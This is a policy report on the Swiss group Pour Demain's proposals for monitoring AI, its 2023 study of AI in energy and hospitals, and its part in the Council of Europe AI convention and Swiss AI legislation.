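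To learn where AI is in use, officials only have to count systems and note their purpose, but to learn how dangerous a system is, they need to know how often it fails, which takes tests or accident reports. Marti and Schaufelberger began from two gaps in knowledge: nobody knew how error-prone AI was in critical infrastructure such as the power supply, or when an AI system evaluated a job application instead of a person. Counting systems can show where AI evaluates job applications, but not how error-prone it is in critical infrastructure.

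A federal office or the cantons would commission and control the work. Universities would do most of it, while the government would host the combined datasets and search tools. Organisations with industry knowledge, such as the electricity grid operator Swissgrid, would take part, and civil society would have a voice. Marti and Schaufelberger wanted a public body in charge so that the results would be useful for political decisions, officials would learn about the technology, and the state would not depend on outsiders.

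The proposal argued that monitoring would also benefit businesses by revealing new markets for AI and alerting them to its risks. The projects would examine only products on sale and would not seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could expect. This probably made the idea easier for companies to accept, but it also made the safety goal much harder to reach, since an ordinary customer rarely sees a supplier's test results.

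The proposed monitoring would build on existing data, including the National Cyber Security Centre's figures on cyber incidents and the government's list of its own AI projects. Another source was the *Swiss AI Report* (2022), a survey of 92 companies, of which 28% had a dedicated AI budget and 39% were looking for data scientists. Such a survey is useful for the first goal but provides little information about accidents.

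### Counting image recognition in hospitals

The first of two pilot projects was to cover one area of critical infrastructure and one type of AI. Marti and Schaufelberger's example was image recognition in hospitals, the kind of software that can spot cancer in medical images. The project would run roughly as follows:

1. The Federal Office of Public Health or the conference of cantonal health directors commissions it.
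2. An existing team in the administration, or a university group such as the ETH AI Center in Zurich, takes a sample of hospitals.
3. The team looks for signs of the software in publications, patents and public statements by hospitals, companies and universities. Alternatively, it surveys the hospitals.
4. It estimates how common the software is.
5. Depending on the result, it gathers more detail or draws a new sample for another AI system or another field.
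6. An outside evaluator can judge whether the project worked.

The plan is cheap and could start quickly. Its weak point is the third step, because a search of public documents would find research hospitals, which publish papers and file patents, but miss many others. A small regional hospital that buys a scanner with built-in image recognition may never mention it in public.

A survey avoids this problem but depends on replies. Suppose the team asks 60 hospitals, 30 reply, and 18 of those use the software. That is 60% of those that replied, but the share among all 60 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 30 use it, to 80%, if all of them do. The team could narrow the range by phoning the hospitals that didn't reply.

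Even a perfect count would not show whether the software misses tumours. To find out, the team would have to compare the software's results with confirmed diagnoses, which would require patient data and the cooperation of hospitals and manufacturers. The plan's fifth step allows for this comparison, but the plan does not specify how the team would get the data.

### Choosing what to monitor next

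Marti and Schaufelberger called the second pilot "meta-monitoring". In it, a team would decide which subjects beyond critical infrastructure most needed monitoring, and how to monitor them. The team would first list criteria, including the likely effect of AI on a field and the expected benefit of monitoring it, and then use them to rank possible subjects such as self-driving cars, surveillance systems, social media and weapons. It would give special attention to neglected subjects. Marti and Schaufelberger noted that the public hardly discussed AI in energy companies but discussed AI on social media fairly widely.

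The same project would test methods such as surveys of IT managers, media research, automated searches of websites and possibly scans of computer networks. It would borrow from other early-warning systems, such as those for drought in agriculture, and from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of AI statistics.

Critical infrastructure did not have to go through this ranking because the workshop participants had already suggested it for the first pilot. That is defensible, since failures in a hospital or power grid are plainly serious and the ranking could easily have taken up the first year. But it means that the choice of hospitals rested on the participants' judgement rather than on the criteria that later projects would have to meet.

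Ideally a government body, such as the federal AI competence network (CNAI), would commission the second pilot. If none did, an outside organisation could start without the state and try to win over the administration with good results.

### The difficulties

Marti and Schaufelberger admitted three difficulties. The first was that Switzerland had no clear definition of AI, which made it hard to separate AI from other automation. They proposed describing the systems under study in advance and borrowing a definition from the OECD or the EU. This works for a narrow project, because radiologists can agree on what counts as image recognition, but it works less well for monitoring many fields over many years. The EU was still negotiating its definition in 2022, and a change of definition can sharply raise the number of systems counted as AI even if hospitals buy no new ones.

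The second question was whether the state should single out one technology at all, since monitoring only AI could cause officials to miss other developments. Marti and Schaufelberger replied that experts and growing investment pointed to the importance of AI, that a specialised programme could deliver better results than a general one, and that it need not replace the monitoring of other technologies. The first point is sound, but a general programme could also give AI more attention. They offered no comparison to support the second. The strongest answer is probably the low cost. The motion in parliament named a price of a few hundred thousand francs a year, which would pay for two or three specialists and take little away from anything else.

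The third was the legal basis. Marti and Schaufelberger thought that federal offices' existing mandates were enough for pilots, though broader monitoring might need new legislation. This seems right for a voluntary survey and public documents. But health care is mainly a cantonal matter, as the Federal Council often points out. It rejected a national campaign on endometriosis partly because it had no legal basis for one, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Ergänzung zur Tagesordnung* (2024), a supplement to the agenda. Collecting facts requires less authority than running a campaign, and the cantonal health directors could have commissioned the hospital project themselves. But a legal basis for asking questions does not oblige anyone to answer, so voluntary monitoring would be weakest where a hospital or company had something to hide.

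### The motion came before the workshop

Marti and Schaufelberger wrote that members of parliament had filed the first motions on AI monitoring in the first half of 2022. The only motion from those months that fits is one Meret Schneider, a Green member of the National Council, filed on 17 March 2022. The plural "motions" is probably a translation error, because the German version, Reatch and Pour Demain's *Monitoring von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)*, uses *Vorstösse*, a word for parliamentary requests of any kind.

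One of these was an interpellation, which asks the Federal Council for information without ordering it to do anything. Schneider filed it at the end of the summer session. It appears in *KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, a slide presentation by Min Li Marti, a Social Democratic member of the National Council. The table shows the requests listed in the presentation that concern monitoring AI or listing the government's AI systems.

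| Date | Sponsor | Request | What it asked | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2021 | François Pointet, Green Liberal | Interpellation | Which state processes use AI, and will the government regularly publish a list? | Closed |
| 16 December 2021 | Marionna Schlatter, Green | Motion | A public register of automated decision systems in the federal administration | Not yet debated in March 2023 |
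| 17 March 2022 | Meret Schneider, Green | Motion | A federal programme to monitor and anticipate progress in AI | Government recommended rejection; no vote found |
| 17 June 2022 | Meret Schneider | Interpellation | How can the government track AI outside its own offices? | Closed |
| 28 September 2022 | Min Li Marti, Social Democrat | Question | How complete is the list of federal AI projects? | Closed |

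Schneider's motion and the white paper clearly share a source. Both give the same three reasons for keeping the government in charge, in the same order, and one example, about closer contact with research and industry and more expertise in the government's own use of AI, is identical in German. Pour Demain or Reatch may have given Schneider a draft in March. Marti and Schaufelberger may equally have copied from the motion, which was public by the summer, or a third person may have supplied both texts. The first explanation fits the way outside groups often work in Bern, but nothing on record confirms it. If it is right, Pour Demain helped bring the idea to parliament before it held the workshop.

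Schneider had asked the government to watch and anticipate progress in AI, mainly so that Switzerland would not fall behind or react too late, while the white paper dealt more with systems already in use, for instance in hospitals. Her interpellation of 17 June is closer to the white paper. In it she mentions power cuts and the diagnosis of illnesses, and asks whether the cyber security centre, which was about to become a federal office, could track AI incidents and get a department for AI. She may well have taken these questions from the workshop, although its exact date is not known.

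The Federal Council recommended rejecting the motion, saying that its digital strategy already provided for monitoring new technologies and that CNAI covered the part on AI. It also pointed to a training programme for officials, a review of its AI guidelines for the administration, a study of whether to regulate communication platforms, and a forum where officials met industry, researchers and civil society. It argued that together these measures ensured monitoring of the use of AI by the federal government.

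The German phrase can mean either that the government monitors the use of AI or that the government's own use is itself monitored. Most of the measures fit only the second meaning, but the motion was about AI in general, including a possible power cut caused by a faulty algorithm, so the reply left the main request largely unanswered. The reply was probably public by the summer session, so the workshop participants may already have known that the Federal Council opposed the motion. That would explain why the white paper stresses that most of Switzerland's AI is outside the federal administration.

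Schneider's motion was still pending two years later, when it appeared on the National Council's agenda for the spring session of 2024. Gerhard Andrey, another Green, had taken it over by then. The session was the last chance for a vote before the two-year limit expired on 17 March 2024. The National Council probably rejected the motion or let it lapse. A search found no record of a vote, and no sign that the motion ever reached the Council of States.

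### The follow-up

Pour Demain and the Franxini Project planned further talks with politicians, researchers and officials in the second half of 2022 to work out the details of the pilots. No account of these talks turned up, but Marti and Schaufelberger published an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a leading Swiss daily, on 14 November 2022. Its title, listed on Marti's Weblaw author page, *David Marti*, translates as "Switzerland needs a clearer view of artificial intelligence".

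OpenAI released ChatGPT sixteen days later, which makes it very hard to judge what the article achieved. Min Li Marti's presentation lists three requests on AI from January to November 2022, and seven from mid-December to mid-March. Many of the seven concerned subjects in the news, such as false statements by chatbots. Pour Demain may have influenced some of them, but the news gave members an obvious reason to file them anyway.

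One of the seven was another interpellation by Schneider, who asked whether private companies followed the principles the government had set for its own AI. The Federal Council replied that it could not judge this, because its rules applied only to the federal administration. This reply supports the case for monitoring better than anything in the white paper, because the government itself confirmed that it did not know.

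### What the government tracks now

The federal government has since learned more about its own use of AI and about the rules that apply to AI in general. As far as the record shows, it has not set up regular monitoring of AI in hospitals, power companies or the rest of the economy, and it has not commissioned either pilot project.

Its list of AI projects in the administration comes closest to the white paper's goal of transparency, but the proposal cannot have led to the list, which CNAI already kept in 2022 and the white paper named as a source of data. Min Li Marti's question of September 2022 suggests that the list was incomplete. She asked when the government would finish it, whether it would add information on the origin, workings and risks of the projects, and how CNAI would learn about AI in the more independent parts of the administration. Others outside parliament also wanted a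 register. The University of Basel's white paper *Transparency through a public register on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* dealt with the same issue. The Mercator foundation supported that paper and seems also to have supported the Franxini Project.

In December 2022 the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) published *Monitoring of the "Artificial Intelligence" Guidelines for the Confederation*. It sounds like the proposed monitoring, but it evaluated how federal bodies applied seven guidelines that the Federal Council had adopted in 2020. The government had announced this review in its reply to Schneider's motion, so it was not a result of the white paper either.

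Later measures also did little to count AI use in the wider economy. In November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a review of AI regulation, for which OFCOM described existing and planned rules industry by industry. OFCOM's description covers which laws apply to a hospital's software, for example, but not how many hospitals use it. Since March 2025 the administration has had a strategy for its own use of AI, according to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*. The Swiss Federal Audit Office (EFK) examined how well prepared the administration was to adopt AI, as part of an international audit launched in 2024, according to its *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*.

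Pour Demain later gathered some of the missing information itself in its 2023 study of energy and health care. The white paper had suggested that an outside group might do something similar if the government did not act.

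## The 2023 study of AI in energy and health care

In 2023 Pour Demain interviewed experts from 38 Swiss energy and health care organisations about their use of AI, a year after calling for a government pilot project in critical infrastructure. In the resulting report, whose English title is *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland: Policy Implications for Critical Infrastructure*, Häberli, Marti, Zahn and Stadler expected both sectors to adopt AI rapidly in the coming years.

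### What 38 organisations can show

The study's public summary gives the number of organisations, but not their names, how Pour Demain chose them, how many came from each sector or what the interviewers asked. These details matter because an expert who agrees to talk to a think tank about AI is probably more interested in the subject than most colleagues, and a hospital's head of IT will have different worries from a radiologist. Pour Demain had also argued in 2022 that nobody knew how error-prone AI was in critical infrastructure, so it already had a view of its own before the study.

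Interviews are a good way to find out which worries exist. If 19 of the organisations were power companies picked at random, and one in ten Swiss power companies had a particular worry, the chance that at least one of the 19 had it would be 1 − 0.9^19, or about 86%.

The same sample is weak evidence of how many organisations were using AI in 2023. If ten of the 19 used AI, the true share among all power companies could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, and that assumes the 19 were chosen at random, which is unlikely for a study of this kind. The interviews are still reasonable evidence of what worried people in the two industries.

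### Hospitals

The experts expected AI to improve and personalise health care and to reduce the workload of doctors and nurses. For example, software that drafts discharge letters saves doctors time, and a model that uses a patient's data to predict which drug will work helps personalise treatment.

They were unsure who is liable for automated decisions. If image recognition software marks a scan as clear and the radiologist misses a tumour, the patient could blame the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer. A doctor who checks every scan as carefully as before saves little time, but one who relies on the software may be accused of carelessness. *Recourse To A Decision-support System Based On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the large Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, deals with the liability question.

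Another worry was whether organisations could use AI fairly and securely and keep it under control. In medical AI, a good average can hide unfairness. If software finds 96% of tumours in 900 patients from one group and 76% in 100 patients from another, it finds 94% overall. A hospital that sees only the overall figure would not know that the software misses six times as large a share of tumours in the smaller group.

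### The power supply

For energy, the experts hoped AI would make production and distribution more reliable and the grid more resilient. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, which becomes harder as more power comes from the sun and wind. Better forecasts of supply and demand help operators plan. AI can also analyse measurements from transformers and other equipment to predict which are about to fail, so engineers can replace them in time.

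The liability problem is different in energy. A badly wrong forecast may force a company to buy expensive power at short notice, but the loss stays between the company and its supplier. If a system that controls equipment makes the mistake, thousands of customers who never agreed to its use may lose their electricity. Control is therefore a more serious worry for systems that can act without an operator's approval than for those that only give advice.

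Fairness probably matters less in a control room than in a hospital, but it still matters when a power company uses AI to decide which customers must pay in advance. The summary combines concerns from both sectors, so it is unclear which ones the energy experts stressed.

### Who would certify the AI?

Experts in both sectors noted that AI lacks the evaluation schemes and certificates common for their other technologies. An engineer buying a transformer or a hospital buying an infusion pump can rely on standard tests. For much AI software, the buyer has to trust the supplier or run its own tests, which a small hospital or village power company can hardly do.

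The rules and authorities relevant to this finding differ greatly between the sectors. Health care already has many of them. AI in medical devices falls under the Medical Devices Ordinance, which requires safety, performance and risk management, according to Chambers' legal guide *Information Technology 2026*. Swissmedic, the agency for medicines and medical devices, oversees the market. It has also published guidelines on what it expects of AI-generated elements in medical products, according to the law firm CMS's overview, *AI laws and regulation in Switzerland*.

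The gap the experts described is therefore probably in the cases that medical device certification covers poorly. Software that plans beds or writes letters may not count as a medical device at all. A certificate for image recognition software depends on tests with particular patients and scanners, and the software may do worse in a hospital with older equipment. A sensible rule would require the manufacturer to publish results for separate groups of patients, and the hospital to repeat a small test on its own images before using the software. Swissmedic could deal with the manufacturers, but the cantons would probably have to enforce the hospital tests, because hospitals are mainly a cantonal responsibility.

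Energy has much less existing law on which to build AI rules. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Energieversorgung*, a study for the Swiss Federal Office of Energy, Holles, Fulterer-Burkart and colleagues (2025) found no specific provisions on AI in Swiss energy law. Gas supply has no legislation to build on. The Data Protection Act applies to AI only when the AI processes personal data, so it does not cover a model that predicts the wear on a turbine.

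A rule might require power companies to test an AI system on past data, including days of extreme cold or sudden failures, before it may act without an operator's approval. The obvious authority is the Federal Electricity Commission (ElCom), which regulates the electricity market. Holles and colleagues thought ElCom might eventually monitor how companies manage AI, if necessary on a new legal basis. They also described a precedent in finance. FINMA, which supervises banks and insurers, set out four expectations on AI in November 2023 and has since checked on companies in person, without waiting for an AI law.

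The main argument against requiring certificates is their cost. Holles and colleagues cite an estimate that electricity companies would need 10% higher profits from using AI to offset the highest compliance costs of the EU's AI Act, and note that reported efficiency gains are far larger. This comparison is weak, because a system that makes forecasts 20% more accurate does not raise profits by 20%. The cost would also burden small companies most, because they have fewer uses to spread it over.

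A purely Swiss certificate would also be a problem because manufacturers sell abroad. The federal portal for small and medium-sized companies, kmu.admin.ch, points to the importance of the agreement under which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product assessments. If the EU did not accept a Swiss certificate for AI, manufacturers would need two certificates to sell in both places, and some might not bother with the smaller Swiss market. This is another reason why Pour Demain's later interest in European technical standards makes sense.

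### What Pour Demain recommended

The summary includes the experts' worries but not the recommendations that Häberli, Marti, Zahn and Stadler drew from them, and no other account of the recommendations turned up. The hospital and power company rules above therefore illustrate what the finding implies and are not Pour Demain's proposals.

The closest evidence of what Pour Demain wanted from the government that year is a joint list of demands it signed in November 2023. It did so with AlgorithmWatch CH, CH++, opendata.ch and the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), which published the list. The signatories asked Switzerland to invest in research on making AI explainable, trustworthy and environmentally sustainable, and argued that their demands would give everyone involved legal certainty. The last point fits the uncertainty over liability that Pour Demain had found in its interviews.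 However, the list covered AI in general and five organisations had to agree on it, so it is a poor substitute for the study's conclusions.

### Power companies in 2025

Much better figures on energy now exist from Holles and colleagues, who surveyed 110 Swiss power and gas companies. A quarter used AI, 36% planned to and 38% did neither. Only about 28 companies used AI, and nearly all of them used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. About ten used it regularly, while 17 were still experimenting. Simple AI models were more established, with about 20 companies using them routinely.

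A quarter of the 110 energy suppliers in the study used AI, but the study overstates this as a quarter of all Swiss suppliers. Switzerland has at least 600, so fewer than one in five took part, and large companies were both more likely to use AI and probably more likely to reply. If none of the others used AI, the true share would be about 5%. But the 110 companies supply more than 80% of Swiss end consumers, according to Eraneos, the consultancy that carried out the study, so AI could affect most households even if most suppliers have never tried it.

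The definition of AI also makes the count uncertain. Holles and colleagues used the broad definition from the OECD and the AI Act, which includes simple statistical models as long as they do more than follow fixed rules. A company that has forecast demand with such a model for 15 years may not have thought of it as AI when filling in the questionnaire.

Pour Demain's forecast of rapid adoption was plausible but not yet confirmed when Holles and colleagues published their results in April 2025. It may look more accurate now. If every company that planned to adopt AI has since done so and none has stopped, 62% of the 110 companies would be using it.

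Companies' concerns about AI had changed less than the technology itself. They ranked a lack of knowledge third and unclear rules fourth among the difficulties of using AI. According to the study, 82% of companies had included AI at least partly in their risk management. That figure probably covers only companies already using AI, since 38% of the participants had no plans to use it.

Nobody had yet measured how much AI affects the security of supply. Holles and colleagues built a model to estimate the effect, but warned that their numbers were only a first indication because there was no proper scientific method for measuring it. The study can therefore help a company identify risks, but does not reliably show how large they are.

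The study made nine recommendations, under which the industry would act first. Companies would share their experience, ideally with the energy office involved, and develop common principles for managing AI. The industry associations would repeat the survey every year and turn it into an AI index. Authorities would consider binding rules only later, after seeing the results and how the AI Act worked in practice.

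The annual survey resembles the monitoring that Pour Demain proposed in 2022, except that Pour Demain wanted a public body to run it. An association that surveys its own members will probably get more replies, but it has little reason to publish embarrassing ones. Plans of this kind are not always carried out. Under the electricity law, grid operators receive budgets for innovation, and the government intended to monitor how they spent them, but Holles and colleagues found that no uniform monitoring existed.

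The study has its own conflict of interest, because Eraneos advertises itself to energy companies as an AI partner and benefits if they adopt AI and if the rules remain light. This casts less doubt on the survey figures than on the recommendations, although a consultancy may also prefer to find an industry at the start of a big change. The energy office left responsibility for the conclusions to the consultants, so the conclusions are not government policy.

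### Hospitals and cyberattacks

The newer evidence for health care is much thinner. *How mature is Switzerland in AI?*, the IT company ti&m's account of its study with the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, describes the health sector as catching up but still behind banks and insurers. This fits Pour Demain's expectation of growing use, but does not show how many hospitals use AI, or for what. A survey of hospitals, like the one of power companies, would be the most useful next step.

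Security has changed the most since 2023, though mainly because attackers use AI. Switzerland has confirmed five cyberattacks by AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. Constantin (2026) reported in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that three targeted operators of critical infrastructure and two succeeded. It is unclear whether any of the targets was a hospital or power company. Swissinfo reports almost daily attacks of all kinds on Swiss critical infrastructure.

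Since April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks to the government, so some of the missing information now exists. This does little to address the concerns raised in the interviews, because the duty doesn't cover software that misses tumours or misjudges demand without an attack. A Federal Council report from December 2025 on AI and cybersecurity acknowledges that energy and medical care depend heavily on working IT systems.

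Better security can also conflict with certification. Constantin reported that the National Cyber Security Centre now wants critical security fixes within 24 hours. A hospital usually can't change the software of a certified device itself and has to wait for the manufacturer, which must make sure the fix doesn't affect the device's performance. This takes longer when the certificate is based on a more thorough test. Any scheme that provides the certificates the experts asked for will need a quick procedure for security fixes.

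### What came of the study

An online catalogue of AI resources lists the study under "Trustworthy AI". No press report, official citation or response from the two industries turned up, but this is weak evidence that nobody noticed the study, since trade magazines and officials' working papers are hard to search. Its best-documented reach is the interviews about AI with experts at 38 organisations, which gave Pour Demain, a small group, contacts in two industries that it would otherwise have struggled to make.

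The postulate behind the energy office's study is a more interesting lead. Postulate 23.3957 asked for an analysis of whether AI in the energy sector needed regulation to keep the energy supply secure. Going by its number, it dates from 2023, the same year as Pour Demain's study, and its subject is close to that of the study's energy half. If the sponsor had read the study or spoken to Pour Demain, this would be a clear case of influence on the government's agenda.

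However, no evidence was found connecting the two. It is unclear which came first, because Pour Demain's report is dated only by year. By then, ChatGPT had made AI a constant subject in parliament and the war in Ukraine had done the same for energy security, so a member could easily have combined the topics without help.

The federal review of AI rules that began in November 2023 also reached conclusions similar to the experts'. In the part on individual industries, OFCOM (BAKOM in German) names untraceable decisions, data protection and discrimination as the main concerns, with priorities that vary by industry. Many AI reports from those years list the same concerns, so the similarity is not evidence that officials used Pour Demain's study.

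## The Council of Europe convention and Swiss AI law

In 2023, while Pour Demain was interviewing hospitals and power companies, it was applying for a seat at the talks on an international AI treaty. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, on 17 May 2024. The Swiss Federal Council has since based its plans for AI law on the treaty, so anyone who influenced the treaty has indirectly influenced those plans.

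### What the convention requires

The convention requires each state that joins to adopt or maintain laws or other measures to carry it out, and to do more where harm is more likely or more serious, according to eucrim's *Spotlight Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Its principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Governments must also assess and reduce risks, and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. A canton that uses software to pick out welfare claims for inspection, for instance, would have to check whether the software singles out foreigners, keep records, and give the people affected a way to complain. The convention does not ban any particular use of AI, but governments must consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.

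The convention is much less strict with private companies than with public authorities. A company that acts for a public authority has to meet the same standards as the authority. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each government choose between applying the convention's rules and dealing with the risks by other suitable means, and the government has to declare its choice. As Bär & Karrer's *No Swiss AI Act* explains, the convention does not bind private parties directly, so a customer who thinks a bank's AI has treated her unfairly cannot sue the bank under it. She would need a Swiss law that gives her that right. The convention also excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet in use.

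Some negotiators had wanted a more ambitious treaty. Mario Hernández Ramos, who led the Spanish delegation, said in June 2024 at EuroDIG, an annual European forum on internet policy, that governments without AI laws of their own would accept only very general principles, so others had to give up some of their ambitions. EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) contains the transcript. Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked from the audience what a binding treaty adds if a government can leave companies to regulate themselves. David Fairchild, the head of the Canadian delegation, replied that a limited treaty was better than none and that later protocols could improve it.

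Benedek's objection is strong for companies but weaker for public authorities, which cannot escape the convention in this way. Hernández Ramos pointed out that the AI Act binds companies in EU countries anyway. The gap therefore matters most in non-EU countries such as Switzerland.

### Pour Demain at the talks

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence began its work in 2022 and finished the convention's text in March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries negotiated it, while companies, civil society and academics took part as observers without a vote.

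Pour Demain joined the committee's work on the convention about halfway through. The Council of Europe (2023) participant list for the committee's April 2023 meeting includes it as a candidate for observer status, with David Marti as founder and Patrick Stadler as co-founder. By the final meeting, from 11 to 14 March 2024, Pour Demain was a regular participant, and Marti attended for it.

The Council of Europe's list for that last meeting names 31 civil society, academic and other private organisations, 20 of which sent someone. The Future Society, which has a budget of about €2 million, did not. Google, Meta and Microsoft also sent no one, and only four of the 24 companies and industry bodies in the "partner internet companies" category were represented. These absences made it easier for a small group to be heard, but the companies may have preferred to talk to governments privately.

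The best evidence of Pour Demain's access is who else took part. Switzerland's delegation in April 2023 had seven members: three from OFCOM, two from the Federal Office of Justice and two from the foreign ministry. The same three bodies are now drafting the Swiss bill. Thomas Schneider, a vice-director of OFCOM, also chaired the committee. When he moderated the EuroDIG session on the finished treaty, the programme listed as speakers the heads of the Spanish and Canadian delegations, a policy manager from Meta, and Marti, Pour Demain's founder. Marti did not appear, and Schneider told the audience that this was unusual for Marti, so the two had probably met fairly often.

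None of this shows that Pour Demain changed the convention's text. No record was found of an amendment it proposed, and the committee had been working for about a year when Pour Demain was still applying for observer status. The convention's application to companies was also weaker than Marti wanted.

### Marti's analysis

*Die KI-Konvention des Europarats* (Marti 2024), published in the legal journal Jusletter IT on 4 July 2024, traces the convention's origin, goes through its eight chapters, and ends with three difficulties: its scope, whether its principles and risk management can work, and how countries will follow up and cooperate. Marti calls the convention the first binding international set of rules for AI systems and stresses that governments need to hold technology companies accountable at the beginning of the AI value chain.

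The value chain is the series of organisations that take a model from training to use. For example, a developer trains a large model, a software firm turns it into a tool for sorting job applications, and an employer buys the tool. If the model rates women's applications lower, the employer may notice after a few hundred decisions, but it cannot see the training data or retrain the model. The software firm can add a filter to its tool, but only the developer can fix the problem for everyone who builds on the model.

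Developers reasonably reply that most harm depends on how a model is used, and that they cannot foresee that someone will sort job applications with a general model. The AI Act places some duties on the providers of general-purpose models and others on the high-risk systems built with them, while the convention lets each government decide how to divide the duties. Most large developers are in the United States and China. China did not take part in the negotiations, and the United States signed but could still choose loose measures for its companies. The treaty can therefore do little about these developers unless their home governments want it to.

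Switzerland can hardly fill this gap alone. A developer that dislikes a Swiss rule could withdraw from a market of nine million people far more easily than from the EU's 450 million. But a Swiss rule that copied the EU's duties for large models would cost a developer almost nothing extra and give Swiss authorities a right to information that they would otherwise have to request from Brussels. That seems the most practical form of Marti's demand, though it is unclear whether he has proposed this.

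Marti also pointed to unsolved technical problems in applying the principles. If a law requires an AI system to be reliable, someone has to decide which tests show that it is. The experts in Pour Demain's 2023 study had already noted that AI lacks the certificates common for their other equipment. This problem is the strongest link between Pour Demain's early Swiss work and its later interest in testing methods and standards.

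Pour Demain is still an observer at the Council of Europe. It is one of 34 entries in *Civil Society*, the list of observers to CDNET, a newer committee. The list also includes AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss branch of an organisation that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights.

### The Federal Council's decision

The Federal Council ordered its review of AI regulation in November 2023, six months before the Council of Europe adopted the convention. OFCOM's overview drew on three analyses, which covered Swiss and international law, rules in individual sectors, and 20 other countries.

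The Federal Office of Justice concluded in its legal analysis, published by BAKOM (OFCOM), that existing Swiss law already applies fully to AI. Ratifying the convention would require some changes to the law, and moving closer to the AI Act would require extensive legislation. This left the government with roughly three options. It could continue sector by sector under existing law, ratify the convention and change the law where necessary, or ratify the convention and also follow the EU.

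On 12 February 2025, the Swiss Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and change Swiss law where necessary. Work on rules for individual sectors such as health care and transport would continue, according to the Council's press release that day, *AI regulation* (2025). Any changes to the law should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures would supplement the legal changes. The law firm Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation* stressed that there would be no Swiss equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

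Answering questions from a member of parliament, the Federal Council said the rules would mainly affect the state but would also hold private actors accountable where their AI might affect fundamental rights, according to datenrecht.ch. It said its approach also allowed specific measures on product safety and on particularly risky applications.

Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025. By September 2026 it was one of 21 signatories, along with Canada, Japan and the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Switzerland must ratify the convention before the rules bind it, and the Federal Council wants to change Swiss law as part of the ratification project.

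### Where the bill stands

There is still no public draft in December 2026. OFCOM's web page *Artificial Intelligence* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for a consultation draft. The updated page, *Artificial Intelligence* (28 October 2026), puts the consultation in spring 2027 and gives no reason for the delay. A consultation normally lasts at least three months, and parliament takes up the bill only after that, so a law in force before 2029 would be quick by Swiss standards.

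OFCOM lists five subjects for the draft: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Officials had discussed a longer list with outsiders on 27 October 2025, at a Federal Office of Justice working day on the convention. The factsheets for that day, the Swiss government's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*, cover nine topics, including four of OFCOM's five. OFCOM's list omits three of the others: "red lines" (uses of AI that the law should forbid), democracy, and innovation and research. Such a short list is only a rough guide to a bill, but it suggests that outright bans are not a priority.

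The non-binding part of the plan has moved faster. In October 2026 OFCOM presented a survey of what federal offices are doing about AI in each sector, and a guide to help associations and companies write their own codes of conduct. The guide offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail. According to the Swiss government, Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, whose department includes OFCOM, has also chaired a meeting on self-regulation where the media and energy industries presented ideas.

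### Pour Demain's requests and the government's plan

Marti's article and a joint list of demands show what Pour Demain wanted from governments as these plans took shape. Pour Demain had signed the list with AlgorithmWatch CH and three other groups in November 2023. It may well have made further requests to the officials directly.

| Request | Source | Government's plan, October 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
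| Hold technology companies accountable at the start of the value chain | Marti, 2024 | Rules mainly for the state, and for companies where fundamental rights are at stake | Partial at best |
| Solve the technical problems of applying the principles | Marti, 2024 | Risk assessment in the bill; industry standards and guidelines outside it | Partial |
| Fund research on explainable, trustworthy and sustainable AI | Joint list, 2023 | Not among the bill's five subjects | None visible |
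| Legal certainty for everyone involved | Joint list, 2023 | A bill, but not before 2027 | Too early to tell |

The partial matches are weak evidence of influence. Article 16 requires any government that ratifies the convention to have some form of risk assessment, and the drafters would have discussed companies even if Marti had not mentioned them. The bill's five subjects also leave out liability, the clearest concern of the hospital and energy experts in 2023, though other laws may deal with it.

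It is unconfirmed whether Pour Demain has also asked for a Swiss body to test advanced models. Such a request would fit its interests, since officials supervising AI need someone who can run tests to check developers' claims. The nearest official idea is to expand a federal AI coordination office, which the Federal Council told the National Council in September 2025 it would examine, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*. Such an office can bring departments together, but testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation. For a country of Switzerland's size, it may make more sense to use the results of foreign testing bodies and employ a few people who can judge them.

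### Campaigners, business and ministers

The director of AlgorithmWatch CH blames lobbying for the delay. Companies that expect new duties certainly have a motive to delay them. But the delay, from the end of 2026 to spring 2027, is only a few months, and a bill that three departments have to agree on can easily run that late without any lobbying. Lobbying explains the plan's scope better than its timing, but even that is hard to prove, since the government announced in its first decision that it wanted few general rules.

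Pour Demain and AlgorithmWatch CH both attended the treaty talks and signed the 2023 demands, and neither thinks voluntary codes are enough. Their emphasis probably differs. AlgorithmWatch CH focuses on people subject to algorithmic decisions, such as job applicants and tenants, while Pour Demain has shifted its focus towards the companies that build the most powerful models. A bill on transparency and non-discrimination is closer to AlgorithmWatch CH's agenda, so AlgorithmWatch CH will have the better claim to success if the bill passes roughly as planned.

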